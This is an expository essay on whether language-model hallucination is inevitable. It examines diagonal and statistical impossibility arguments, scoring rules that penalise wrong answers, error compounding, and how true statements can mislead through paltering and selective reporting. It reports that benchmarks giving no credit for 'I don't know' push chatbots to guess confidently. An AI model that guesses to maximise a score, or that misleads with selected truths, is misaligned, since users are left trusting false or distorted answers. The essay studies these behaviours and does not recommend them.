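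Programs that process their own text provide a standard example. Let A contain the programs that print "no" when someone runs them on their own text, and let B contain those that print "yes". Other programs print something else or never finish, so they belong to neither set. Now suppose that a system, F, always finishes with "yes", "no" or "I don't know". For every program in A or B, it correctly answers the question "Does this program print 'no' when run on its own text?" Then:

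1. F prints "yes" for every program in A and "no" for every program in B.
2. We can write a program, G, that prints whatever F prints, except that it changes "I don't know" to "no".
3. G is also right about every program in A and B, because F never abstains on those.
4. G always prints "yes" or "no", so G itself is in A or B.
5. If G is in A, it prints "no" on its own text, but by line 3 it prints "yes".
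6. If G is in B, it prints "yes" on its own text, but by line 3 it prints "no".
7. So there is no such system as F.

Like Tom, G has to answer whether its own answer will be no. F could have declined the question, but we assumed F never declines a question about a program in A or B.

Imamura proves that no computable system that always halts can be sound and answer every question about both sets of an inseparable pair. His main example is the set of sentences that a theory proves and the set that it refutes, for theories covered by Rosser's version of Gödel's theorem. This goes further than Gödel's sentence G, which the theory leaves undecided, because a sound system that always halts must decline to answer even some questions that the theory settles.

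In fact, it has to decline infinitely many settled questions. If it declined only finitely many, we could put their answers in a database and get a system that answered all the settled questions, which the theorem rules out.

Patience would help with any one of these questions. If a program prints "yes" or "no" on its own text, we can find this out by running it for long enough. A system could do this for every program without ever being wrong, but when it came to a program that never finishes, the person who asked would wait for ever. (Imamura proves a similar limit for systems that may run for ever, using sets that are harder to separate.)

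The limit also disappears for simpler theories, such as Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication. An algorithm can correctly settle every question in it. Xu and colleagues nevertheless include it among the problems on which models are prone to hallucinate, because the time an algorithm needs can grow like 2 to the power of 2ᶜⁿ, where n is the length of the statement and c is a constant. Here too, a system that runs out of time can say so instead of giving a wrong answer.

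### Gödel and Turing in the Loki survey

Popular claims that Gödel or Turing proved hallucination inevitable often leave out the conditions of their theorems. A good example is the argument in *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, a survey of hallucination research by Li, Wang and colleagues (2025). They distinguish factual errors, failures to follow the user's instructions, and logical inconsistencies, and argue that all three are unavoidable.

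For factual errors, they cite Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. They argue that because transformers, the networks behind most language models, have great expressive power, a model will always generate statements that nobody can verify. But Gödel's theorem is about consistent theories with axioms and rules of proof, and great expressive power doesn't make a network such a theory. If we counted everything a chatbot might print as a theorem, some of those theorems would contradict each other, so Gödel's theorem still wouldn't apply.

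An unverifiable statement also needn't be false. Under the survey's formula, a statement is unverifiable if no single item in the training data implies it. Suppose a model learns from one document that it is raining and from another that the path gets wet when it rains. "The path is wet" is then unverifiable under the formula because neither document alone implies it, even though the two together do.

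Li and colleagues also say that statements that can be neither proved nor disproved inevitably lead to hallucinations. Suzuki and colleagues give the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, as a counterexample. A model asked whether the hypothesis is true can correctly reply that the usual axioms of set theory neither prove nor disprove it.

The argument about instructions is meant to be a reduction that uses a problem no program can solve, deciding whether any given program M accepts an input w. Li and colleagues suppose that a program D could decide whether a model had understood what a user wanted. They define a second program that accepts when D accepts and rejects when D rejects, then claim a contradiction because the problem about M has no solution. But the second program only repeats D's verdict on the model, and nothing connects that verdict with whether M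 accepts w. The same reasoning would show that no program could recognise even numbers, since we could define a second program that repeated the first one's verdict and then mention that the problem about M has no solution.

They add that a model can't determine in advance when its output will end, and can't examine all of the infinitely many possible answers. Engineers can deal with the first difficulty by stopping every output at, say, 1,000 tokens. The second doesn't prevent correct answers, since a calculator can compute that 2 + 2 = 4 without examining the infinitely many wrong sums.

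For logical inconsistencies, they appeal to Gödel's second theorem, which shows that a consistent theory with enough arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. This is no reason to expect contradictions, because a consistent theory never proves one, even though it can't prove this about itself. An inconsistent theory can prove its own consistency, because it can prove everything.

Li and colleagues argue more convincingly that a model produces its text one token at a time and can't check the whole before finishing it. This helps explain why chatbots contradict themselves. But a system can check a finished text before releasing it, as the systems that use Lean do.

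### Infinitely many errors with a tiny probability

Even if a model errs on infinitely many inputs, users may almost never see an error. Suppose half of the questions users ask are question 1, a quarter are question 2, an eighth are question 3, and so on. A model that is wrong about every question after the twentieth is wrong about infinitely many, but it gives a wrong answer slightly less than once per million questions asked.

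Suzuki and colleagues use this idea to show that their negative theorem is compatible with a positive one. They define the hallucination probability of a model h as:

HP(h) = Pr(h(S) ∉ F₀(S))

S is a question drawn at random from those that users ask, and F₀(S) is the set of acceptable answers to it, which must never be empty. They prove that a training method exists which almost certainly makes this probability as small as we like, under three conditions:

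- The training questions are independent random draws from the same distribution as the users' questions.
- Every answer in the training data is acceptable.
- There are enough examples.

If we also know, for each length, a lower bound on the share of users' questions that are no longer than that, we can say in advance how many examples are enough. Without those bounds, some number is still enough, but we can't say in advance what it is.

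Suzuki and colleagues' proof uses a program they call the Rote Memorizer. It stores the training questions with their answers, repeats the stored answer when a question comes up again, and outputs a blank for anything else. With enough examples, its stored questions will include nearly everything that users ask. That could take an enormous number of examples, since even with only 26 letters and a space there are about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues don't recommend using this program, but they show that no method can do much better in the worst case without stronger assumptions about language.

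They count a blank as a hallucination unless it is an acceptable answer. But a blank doesn't assert anything, so if all the acceptable answers are true, the Rote Memorizer is a truth-only speaker however small its training data, like the system with a database.

A small probability of error wouldn't be enough for a truth-only speaker. A service that erred once in a million answers would give about a thousand wrong answers in every billion. Suzuki and colleagues accept that whether this matters may depend on the use. They mainly argue that when errors are a practical problem, we should blame the data or the algorithm, not the diagonal argument. That seems right, because the diagonal argument gives no reason to expect errors on the questions people actually ask.

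Bowen Xu agrees that a model could make very few errors if the future resembled its training data, which he calls the closed-world assumption. But he thinks an intelligent system has to work in an open world, where that assumption doesn't hold. He divides errors into three kinds. A model that names Chang'an as the capital of China has outdated knowledge, which he doesn't count as hallucination. A model that contradicts its own training data has a false memory, which engineers can in principle correct. The third kind, false generalisation, is the one he thinks is inevitable. He cites Bertrand Russell's turkey, which expects to be fed at the usual time every day until someone slaughters it. He argues that training a second model to detect errors wouldn't solve this, because the detector would have to generalise too.

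The turkey shows that a generalisation from experience can fail, so a model that relies on such generalisations has no guarantee against error, but this doesn't prove that it will err. A model also doesn't have to rely on them, because it can go beyond its records by deduction, as Lean does. To show why a machine shouldn't decline every question outside its records, Bowen Xu imagines one that has learned that 1 + 1 = 2 and that x × 2 = x + x, but answers "I don't know" when asked for 1 × 2. This example counts against his argument, because the machine could deduce the answer from what it has learned. His argument is much stronger for questions that deduction can't settle, such as Nora's question about whether the pharmacist has gone home early today.

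### An auction inside the model

Michał Karpowicz's impossibility theorem, in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, doesn't depend on computability. He pictures a model's parts as bidders in an auction. The parts might be attention heads, which are components that move information between tokens. Each part knows something and tries to influence the answer, and the mechanism that combines them gives each part credits and charges. Karpowicz wants this mechanism to have four properties:

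- **Truthfulness:** no part can do better by misreporting what it knows.
- **Conservation:** the credits and charges add up to zero, which is supposed to prevent the model from becoming more confident than its parts justify.
- **Participation:** no part with relevant knowledge loses by contributing.
- **Optimality:** the mechanism chooses the best answer that the reported knowledge supports.

He proves that no mechanism can have all four when the parts' knowledge is *contested* (roughly, when they all share some relevant fact). The proof draws on an economics theorem by Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont.

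A simplified case with two parts shows why sharing a fact causes trouble. Let the value of an answer be the number of relevant facts in it, and let each part either report what it knows or withhold it. We can then calculate:

interaction = value if both report − value if only the first does − value if only the second does + value if neither does

If one part contains the pharmacy's closing time and the other contains its address, this is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. If both contain only the closing time, it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1.

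To keep the parts truthful, the mechanism must credit each one for its effect on the answer. It can recover those credits only by charging each part an amount that depends solely on the other part's report. The total of such charges always has an interaction of 0, so the charges can't cancel credits whose interaction is −1.

The mathematics is plausible, but it describes an idealised model. The theorem assumes that the information held by the model's parts is statistically independent, which Karpowicz says is usually too strong for neural networks, whose parts share signals. It also treats the parts as if they had preferences about the answer, and requires these preferences to vary smoothly with the information each part holds. Researchers would have to check whether these assumptions hold for a given real model and query.

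He has two further versions that don't need independent knowledge. In one, the parts report probabilities, and their accounts don't balance when they assign different probabilities to the token that actually occurred. In the other, a simplified transformer adds up scores from several channels, and by his accounting the combined answer always has more confidence than the channels supplied. But we can change the size of this gap by dividing the transformer into channels differently, which leaves the output the same, so the gap can't be used to judge whether the output is true.

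Karpowicz accepts this. He defines hallucination as excess confidence, says that such an answer can still be correct, and says that his results don't prove that every model or every query must fail. Even his property of truthfulness concerns whether the parts report what they have encoded. If every part has encoded the wrong closing time from training, they can all report it truthfully and the answer will be false.

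Where the theorem applies, a designer can choose which property to give up. In one of Karpowicz's examples, a user asks about the outcome of talks between two countries. The model has information that the talks took place and that one country wanted a trade agreement, but none about how they ended. It could generate a reply with an invented agreement that cut tariffs by 15 per cent, or one stating that the countries were negotiating over trade and that it has no information about the outcome. Karpowicz says users may find the second reply irritating and unsatisfying, but everything in it is true.

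## The statistical argument, and the option of not answering

Unlike diagonal arguments, the statistical argument gives a reason to expect errors on ordinary questions, such as when somebody was born. It applies to models that have only been pretrained, even if every sentence in their training text is true.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, use the example of a sentence about a woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a certain café last Tuesday because of its good reviews. Many true sentences of this kind exist, but no general rule separates them from false ones. Kalai and Vempala call such facts arbitrary, in contrast to systematic facts such as 572 < 120,523, which a model can get right by learning a rule.

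Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. The training text leaves out some of the true sentences about people's lunches.
2. A model that predicts text well gives the missing truths and everything like them about as much probability, in total, as the missing truths have in real text.
3. Nothing in the training text separates the missing truths from similar falsehoods, so the model spreads this probability over both.
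4. There are far more falsehoods than truths.
5. So nearly all of this probability goes to falsehoods.

Line 2 depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days for which she gives a 30 per cent chance of rain. A language model is calibrated, roughly, if the statements to which it gives a certain probability appear in real text about that often on average.

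To estimate how much the training text leaves out, we can count the facts that appear in it exactly once. Suppose we take one statement out of the text at random. The chance that it appears nowhere else in the text is exactly the share of statements that appear once. The next statement somebody writes is in almost the same position, so the chance that it is new should be about the same. (Alan Turing devised this estimate, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.)

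Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound is:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents, each with at most one fact and no errors. The bound holds for at least 99 per cent of training sets if all the unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true. Suppose there are a million training documents, half the sentences about lunches appear in them only once, there are a million possible falsehoods for every fact, and the model is perfectly calibrated. Then at least 0.5 − 0 − 0.0003 − 0.007, or about 49 per cent, of the model's sentences about lunches will be false.

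### From generating texts to judging them

In 2025 Kalai and colleagues extended this result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". Their method is to compare generating a text with judging whether a text is valid. They imagine a test in which half the texts are valid ones, drawn as often as they occur in real text, and the other half are errors drawn at random. Any language model can take this test if we count it as accepting a text when it gives the text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They prove that:

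err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that the model generates an error.
- err_iiv is the share of texts it misjudges in the test ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- |V| is the number of valid texts.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the probability the model gives to all the texts it accepts and the probability those texts have in real text.

Suppose every text states the birthday of one of 100 people, all mentioned equally often. If we ignore leap years, there are 100 true statements and 36,400 false ones. The training text contains the birthdays of 80 of them. A calibrated model gives each of those 80 true statements a probability of 0.01 and spreads the remaining 0.2 evenly over the 7,300 possible statements about the other 20 people. Each of these gets 1/36,500, which is just below the threshold of 1/36,400, so the model rejects all of them,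 including the 20 true ones.

Half the texts in the test are valid, and a fifth of those concern the 20 missing people, so err_iiv is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The model gives the texts it accepts a probability of 0.8, just as real text does, so δ is 0. The bound is then:

err ≥ 2 × 0.1 − 100/36,400 − 0 ≈ 0.197

The actual error rate is 0.2 × 364/365, or about 0.199, because the model hits the right date once in 365 attempts.

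The factor of 2 comes from the design of the test. Each false text appears in it with probability 1/(2|E|), but a model that accepts the text must generate it with probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. True texts that the model rejects lead to errors less directly. A calibrated model gives the texts it rejects about the same total probability as they have in real text. It gives each of them at most 1/|E|, so the few true ones can't account for much of that total, and the rest goes to false ones.

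The formula also shows how a model can avoid these errors. Suppose we move the 0.2 probability that the model had spread over the 20 missing people to "I don't know". The model now makes no errors, but it gives the texts it accepts a total probability of 1, while they make up only 0.8 of real text. So δ rises to 0.2, and the bound no longer requires any errors.

Pretraining pushes a model away from this solution because it minimises the average loss, −log p̂(x), where p̂(x) is the probability the model gives to each real text x. For a missing birthday, spreading the probability evenly over 365 dates gives a loss of log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits. Giving the true date no probability makes the loss infinite, even if the model honestly says "I don't know" instead.

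### When 20 per cent of birthdays appear once

Kalai and colleagues have a version of the bound for questions. They call a question a singleton if the training examples answer it exactly once, ignoring any that say "I don't know". The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples, N. If each question has one correct answer, chosen at random, then with a probability of at least 99 per cent:

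err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. For birthdays it is 364. If 20 per cent of the birthdays appear exactly once and δ is 0, the result depends on the size of the training set:

| Training examples | Lowest possible error rate |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | no limit (the formula gives a negative number) |
| 1,000,000 | 7.7 per cent |
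| 1,000,000,000 | 18.9 per cent |

This is the source of the often-repeated claim that a base model, meaning one straight from pretraining, should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. If many people's birthdays appear only once in the training data, many others probably don't appear at all, and users will ask about those too. The errors may therefore be about the missing birthdays rather than those that appear once, which a model could memorise.

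Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve the problem. A calibrated model gives that answer about as often as it appears in the text, but doesn't learn to give it only for people whose birthdays are missing from the text.

The bound allows a model to make no errors about the capitals of countries, since these appear many times and their singleton rate is close to 0, and models rarely get them wrong. But chatbots are notorious for inventing references to books and articles, which should also have a low singleton rate because authors and publishers repeat them. The singleton rate therefore can't explain every hallucination. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* suggests that poor models may be responsible for the invented references, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database.

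Trigram models, an older kind of language model, are a simple example of how a poor model causes errors. They predict each word from only the two before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" should be followed by "her mind", and "He lost it and was completely out of" by "his mind". In both cases the trigram model's only input is "out of", so it will be wrong at least half the time, even if its training text contains both sentences a thousand times.

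The bounds also don't predict how often a real model will err. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship experimentally and found that the exact numbers varied greatly with the type of model, its capacity and the data. They therefore studied only the general pattern, which the Nature article says their work largely supports.

### What a model gives up by not guessing

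Kalai and Vempala warn that nobody should take their result to mean that hallucination is inevitable, in spite of their title. Kalai and colleagues say it is inevitable only for base models, and they need the conditions on calibration and missing facts even there. A system such as the one with a database and a calculator escapes the bound because it isn't calibrated. There is some evidence that post-training has the same effect. On a multiple-choice test, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, in which engineers reward a model for good answers. (This was calibration in choosing among A, B, C and D, which differs from the kind in the theorems.)

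Giving up calibration isn't enough by itself to prevent hallucination. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, consider models that give some probability to statements outside their training data, which they call innovation. They prove that, under assumptions like Kalai and Vempala's, any such model will very probably hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated, and that more training data alone won't prevent this. Conversely, if all the training data are true, a model can state a falsehood only by going beyond them.

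Das and Srivastava's theorem rules out guessing about arbitrary facts without error, but it doesn't rule out models that deduce new statements or repeat what they have read. Das and Srivastava assume that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for birthdays but wrong for arithmetic, since a calculator can add two numbers that nobody has added before without choosing at random among the possible answers. They also count as a fact anything that the source of the training data could have produced. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating if it stated a truth that Wikipedia doesn't contain.

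### Why a wrong answer should cost three points

Chatbots could avoid these errors by saying "I don't know" more often. Kalai and colleagues argue that chatbots guess instead because of the tests that developers use to compare models. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A model that guesses a birthday at random then has an expected score of 1/365, while one that answers "I don't know" gets 0. Of the ten popular tests in their 2025 survey, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit.

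They propose choosing a confidence threshold, t, and stating it in the question. A right answer scores 1 and "I don't know" scores 0, while a wrong answer costs:

t / (1 − t)

For a threshold of 0.75, this is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. If a model has a probability c of being right, its expected score for answering is:

c − 3 × (1 − c) = 4c − 3

The expected score for answering is 0.2 when c, the chance of being right, is 0.8 and −0.2 when c is 0.7, so answering raises the expected score only when c is above 75 per cent. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report published with the model, uses a milder rule that deducts one point for a wrong answer, so guessing raises the expected score whenever the guess is more likely to be right than wrong.

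The Nature article describes an experiment with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Four models first answered the questions as usual. Then the researchers added a check. Each model answered every question twice and judged whether its two answers agreed, and the system gave an answer only if they did. We can work out the approximate results from the published scores:

| Model | Right, wrong, declined (as usual) | Right, wrong, declined (with the check) |
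|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 28%, 1% | 61%, 9%, 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 44%, 7% | 42%, 14%, 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 47%, 4% | 36%, 15%, 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 30%, 33% | 34%, 20%, 46% |

The check removed about two-thirds of Gemini's wrong answers, but also a seventh of its right ones. On a test that counts only right answers, all four models scored lower with the check. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the question, the check improved every model's score.

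Telling the models the penalty did not make them cautious enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero when the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9 points, so a program that answered "I don't know" to everything would have scored higher.

### A threshold close to 1

A higher confidence threshold for answering means fewer wrong answers but also fewer answers overall. Suppose a system's confidence is accurate and it is given 1,000 questions. It is 99.95 per cent confident about 300 of them, 98 per cent about 200, 85 per cent about 200, 60 per cent about 200, and 20 per cent about the last 100.

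| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Questions answered | Expected wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 194 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 900 | 114 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 700 | 34 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 500 | 4 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 300 | 0.15 |
| 0.9999 | 9,999 | 0 | 0 |

As fewer errors remain, the system loses more right answers for each error it prevents. Raising the threshold from 0.75 to 0.9 prevents 30 wrong answers and loses 170 right ones. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 prevents only four wrong answers and loses 196 right ones. The system can remove the remaining 0.15 of an error only by not answering at all.

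Real questions won't fall into these neat groups, but any system that relies on probabilities faces the same choice. A threshold below 1 allows some errors, while a threshold of 1 excludes every answer the system has any doubt about. The system can still answer under that rule if it can establish the answer another way, such as by a proof.

Users may not want a system this cautious. Imamura cites experiments by Nirman and colleagues in which many people preferred confident falsehoods to an admission of ignorance. Developers who train models on what users like could therefore end up rewarding guesses, even if they corrected all their tests.

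### How small error rates add up

So far we have counted an answer as one claim, but a chatbot can make hundreds of claims in a single report. If each claim has a probability ε of being false and the errors are independent, the probability that a text with n claims is wholly correct is:

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If errors are independent and the error rate is 0.1 per cent, the chance that a text of 1,000 claims is wholly correct is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Nearly two-thirds of such texts will therefore contain at least one falsehood. For 99 per cent of them to be wholly correct, the error rate would have to be about one in 100,000 claims.

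Errors probably aren't independent. A model that gives the wrong year for a woman's birth may then get her age wrong at every event it describes. For the same average error rate, this clustering makes wholly correct texts more common. If errors always came in groups of ten, a text of 1,000 claims would still contain one error on average, but 90 per cent of such texts would contain none and the other 10 per cent would average ten errors each.

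The penalty for a wrong answer must also depend on the answer's length. A threshold of 0.99 may be strict enough when Nora asks one question about the pharmacy. But if a biography contains 100 claims and the model is 99 per cent sure of each, the chance that they are all true is only 37 per cent (again assuming independence). Kalai and colleagues count the whole biography as an error if any claim in it is false. The model can reduce the risk by leaving out the claims it is least sure of, or by writing a shorter text. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent per claim, a text with ten claims is entirely correct 99 per cent of the time.

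### Error rates in 2026

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is an independent test of how well models recall facts in subjects such as law, health and software engineering. Its results on 1 November 2026 show why it matters what a test counts. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, with 68 per cent of questions right. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest "hallucination rate", at 4 per cent. The test defines that rate as:

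wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

This measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it does not give a right one, rather than the share of its answers that are wrong.

The test also has a net score, which is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. Fable 5.1's net score was 46, so it must have answered about 68 − 46 = 22 per cent of all the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate, as defined above, was therefore about 22/32, or 69 per cent. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11 per cent. It therefore answered about 59 per cent of the questions correctly and 5 per cent wrongly, and declined or only partly answered the rest.

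Argon achieved its 4 per cent while answering fewer than half the questions correctly. This follows from its small number of wrong answers and its net score, which wasn't among the top three and so was at most 46. Someone who wanted as many right answers as possible would choose Fable, but someone who couldn't check the answers might prefer either Gemini model.

Models have improved quickly on this test. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched it in November 2025, the best models gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. By April 2026, Artificial Analysis reported a best accuracy of 57 per cent and a lowest hallucination rate of 17 per cent. These figures aren't strictly comparable with those from November 2026, because version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy. But that change lowered most models' scores, so it can't explain the improvement.

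The results don't measure how often a chatbot errs in everyday use. The original version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* had 6,000 deliberately hard questions, which a language model generated from authoritative sources. According to Voronoi, a website that publishes charts, the European Broadcasting Union found that AI assistants misrepresented news content in 45 per cent of the cases it evaluated. We can't compare this figure with the others, because an assistant can misrepresent a news report without getting a fact about the world wrong.

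None of these systems is a truth-only speaker, even on a short list of questions. Still, the progress supports Kalai and colleagues' view that errors depend partly on how readily a model declines to answer. Carbon gave far fewer wrong answers than Fable, but also fewer right ones.

### Old facts and false sources

The theorems about missing birthdays assume a world that never changes and a training text with no errors. Kalai and Vempala discuss outdated and false data as further causes of hallucination, and say that the cause they study would remain even if engineers removed both. Conversely, a system that never guessed about a missing fact could still repeat an outdated or false one.

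Unlike birthdays, a pharmacy's hours can change. Suppose a fifth of pharmacies change their Saturday hours every year, and a model learned the hours of Nora's pharmacy two years ago. The chance that they are still right is about 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent. With a threshold of 0.75, the model should tell Nora that it doesn't know, even if a thousand documents in its training text give the same hours. To do this, it needs to estimate how old its information is and how quickly facts of that kind change.

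False sources are harder to deal with, because a calibrated model matches its training text, including the errors. Suppose one in ten statements in the text about some subject is false. A base model that matched the text perfectly would generate a falsehood about that subject one time in ten, even if the text covered the subject completely. Kalai and colleagues call this "garbage in, garbage out". They note that post-training removes some of these errors, such as popular misconceptions and conspiracy theories. This is possible because people know from other sources that these claims are false. If every source the developers trust gives the same wrong date for a battle, neither the model nor the people who check its answers will have grounds to reject it.

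A model that uses a search engine can replace old facts with newer ones, and will usually make fewer errors. But a search can find nothing, and then a test that gives no credit for "I don't know" still rewards a guess. A search can also find a page that is false. If the pharmacist changed his hours and forgot to update his website, a model that read the page this morning could give the old hours with high confidence.

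A model that declined every question whose answer might have changed, or whose sources might be mistaken, could answer few questions about the world outside mathematics. It could instead report what a source said and when, like the system that only quotes, but Nora would still have to ring the pharmacist to find out whether he was open.

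## How true statements mislead

A speaker who says only true things can still mislead Nora. For example, a chatbot that only quotes could accurately report that the pharmacy's website lists certain hours, even if those hours are out of date, and she would probably infer that the pharmacy was open.

### A garage around the corner

Paul Grice, who distinguished the meaning of measles spots from the meaning of bus bells, also explained how people make such inferences. In one of his examples, a motorist says he is out of petrol and a passer-by answers that there is a garage around the corner. The motorist concludes that the garage is open, although the passer-by didn't say so. Grice called this kind of unstated message a conversational implicature.

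He thought people could work out implicatures because conversation is usually cooperative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, his rules for cooperative speakers include giving as much information as the conversation requires and no more, trying to say what is true, and being relevant. A course handout, *Grice on Implicature*, sets out the motorist's reasoning roughly like this:

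1. The passer-by's remark would be irrelevant unless he thought the garage was open.
2. The passer-by is being cooperative.
3. So his remark is relevant.
4. So he thinks the garage is open.

There is a garage around the corner, so what the passer-by said is true, but the motorist can still go wrong in several ways. The passer-by may know that the garage is shut and want to get rid of the motorist, in which case line 2 is false. He may never have thought about its opening hours, in which case line 1 is false. Or he may think it is open when it shut an hour ago, in which case line 4 is true but the motorist will still get no petrol.

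A speaker can cancel an implicature without contradicting himself. The passer-by could have added, "but I don't know whether it's open". In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who has implied doubt about whether she sees something red can add that she didn't mean to imply any. A truth-only speaker could prevent many misunderstandings this way, but it would have to foresee them.

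### Lying and misleading

In January 1998 a television interviewer asked President Bill Clinton about Monica Lewinsky, and Clinton answered, "There is not a sexual relationship." The relationship had ended months earlier, so his answer was true if "is" refers only to the present, but it conveyed something false. The philosopher Jennifer Saul uses a similar remark of Clinton's in *Lying, Misleading, and What is Said* to show how lying differs from misleading. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she needs a notion of "what is said" because without it every intentional deception might count as a lie.

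Saul also discusses a dying woman who asks her doctor whether her son is well. The doctor saw him yesterday, when he was fine, but knows that he died soon afterwards. The doctor could lie and say "He's fine", or could truthfully say "I saw him yesterday and he was fine".

Many people think the second answer is morally better. But Saul argues in *Just go ahead and lie* (2012) that deliberately misleading someone is no better than lying if everything else is equal, except in special settings such as the witness stand.

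Whether or not Saul is right about the morality, a doctor who asserts only truths can give the second answer, and the woman will end up with the same false belief. But if she then asks how her son is today, that doctor has to tell her, decline to answer or change the subject, while a doctor willing to lie can lie again.

### Buyers who told the truth about their past

In *Artful Paltering* (2016), Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues studied paltering, the use of true statements to deceive. In one experiment, 80 students each played a landowner negotiating face to face with a buyer who secretly worked for the researchers. The land was worth $36 million to $44 million for ordinary housing and more than $60 million for commercial development. The sellers knew the buyer ran a housing firm, and the researchers prompted them to ask whether he planned to develop the land commercially.

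In the story, none of the buyers planned to build housing. Some said so, and others lied and said they would build housing. A third group didn't state a plan but said things like "We have only ever developed residential property before", which was true in the story. The sellers then wrote down the lowest price they would accept.

| Buyer's answer | Sellers who expected commercial development | Average lowest price |
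|---|---|---|
| The truth about his plan | 92% | $53.6 million |
| A misleading truth | 8% | $46.5 million |
| A lie | 3% | $45.2 million |

The misleading truth worked almost as well as the lie. Rogers and colleagues found no significant difference between the two, though a study this small could easily have missed a modest one. After the sellers learned what the buyers had really planned, they rated the buyers' honesty from 1 to 7. The buyers who had told the truth about their plans averaged 6.0, the palterers 3.0 and the liars 2.3.

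(One of the researchers was Francesca Gino. The blog Data Colada has reported evidence of fraud in other papers of hers, and she has denied committing any. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, three of her co-authors say she took no part in collecting the data for this experiment, and the fourth says he doesn't know.)

People also seem to mind paltering less than lying. In another experiment, participants imagined selling a car that had twice failed to start, and a buyer asked whether it had ever had problems. Some participants could either admit the problems or falsely say there had never been any, and 55 per cent of them lied. Others could either admit the problems or truthfully say that the car had started last week in freezing weather, and 71 per cent chose the misleading truth, even though it gave them a 60 per cent chance of a sale and lying gave the first group an 80 per cent chance.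 A rule against false statements may therefore lead some people to deceive in another way.

### One good trial out of ten

A speaker can also mislead through the choice of which truths to tell. Suppose a new drug either works or is useless, and Nora thinks the two are equally likely. If it works, each trial has a 90 per cent chance of a favourable result. If it is useless, the chance is 50 per cent. A sales representative now tells Nora, truthfully, that a trial of the drug had a favourable result. If he picked the trial at random, she should reason:

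P(works | favourable) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.64

But suppose he searched through ten trials for a favourable one. If the drug works, he was practically certain to find one. If it is useless, his chance of finding one was still 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.999. So she should reason:

P(works | he found one) ≈ 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.999) ≈ 0.5002

His report should leave her belief almost unchanged. If she doesn't know about the search, the report raises her belief to 64 per cent. She also comes to believe, falsely, that he didn't choose the trial for its result.

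Telling her about more of the favourable trials would make things worse. Suppose five of the ten trials were favourable, which is the average number for a useless drug. Each favourable trial multiplies the odds that the drug works by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each unfavourable one multiplies them by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. This gives:

| What the representative reports | Nora's belief that the drug works |
|---|---|
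| One favourable trial | 64% |
| Five favourable trials, without mentioning the others | 95% |
| All ten trials | 0.6% |

Everything he reports is true in all three cases. In the first two, Nora is calculating as if he had left nothing out.

We can't forbid speakers to select which truths they tell, because nobody can say everything they know. *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful Than One Might Initially Think*, a LessWrong essay, points out that even people who say only true things tend to pick the ones that make them look good. Selection is harmless if the listener knows how the speaker selects. If Nora knew the representative always looked for a favourable trial, she would give his report almost no weight.

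### Three listeners on the landing

Philosophers use signalling games to study how messages depend on what listeners expect. David Lewis introduced these games in *Convention* (1969), and Brian Skyrms developed them in *Signals* (2010). In a simple one, Tom can see the pharmacy from his window and Nora can't. He switches a lamp on or off, and she looks at it and decides whether to go. Both want her to go only if the pharmacy is open. They could let "on" mean open and "off" mean shut, or the other way round, and both conventions would work equally well.

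Skyrms measured the information in a signal by how it changes the probabilities of the possible situations. For the lamp, Bayes' rule gives:

P(open | on) = P(on | open) × P(open) / P(on)

To use this formula, Nora needs to know how likely Tom is to switch the lamp on when the pharmacy is open and when it is shut. She can't learn that by looking at the lamp.

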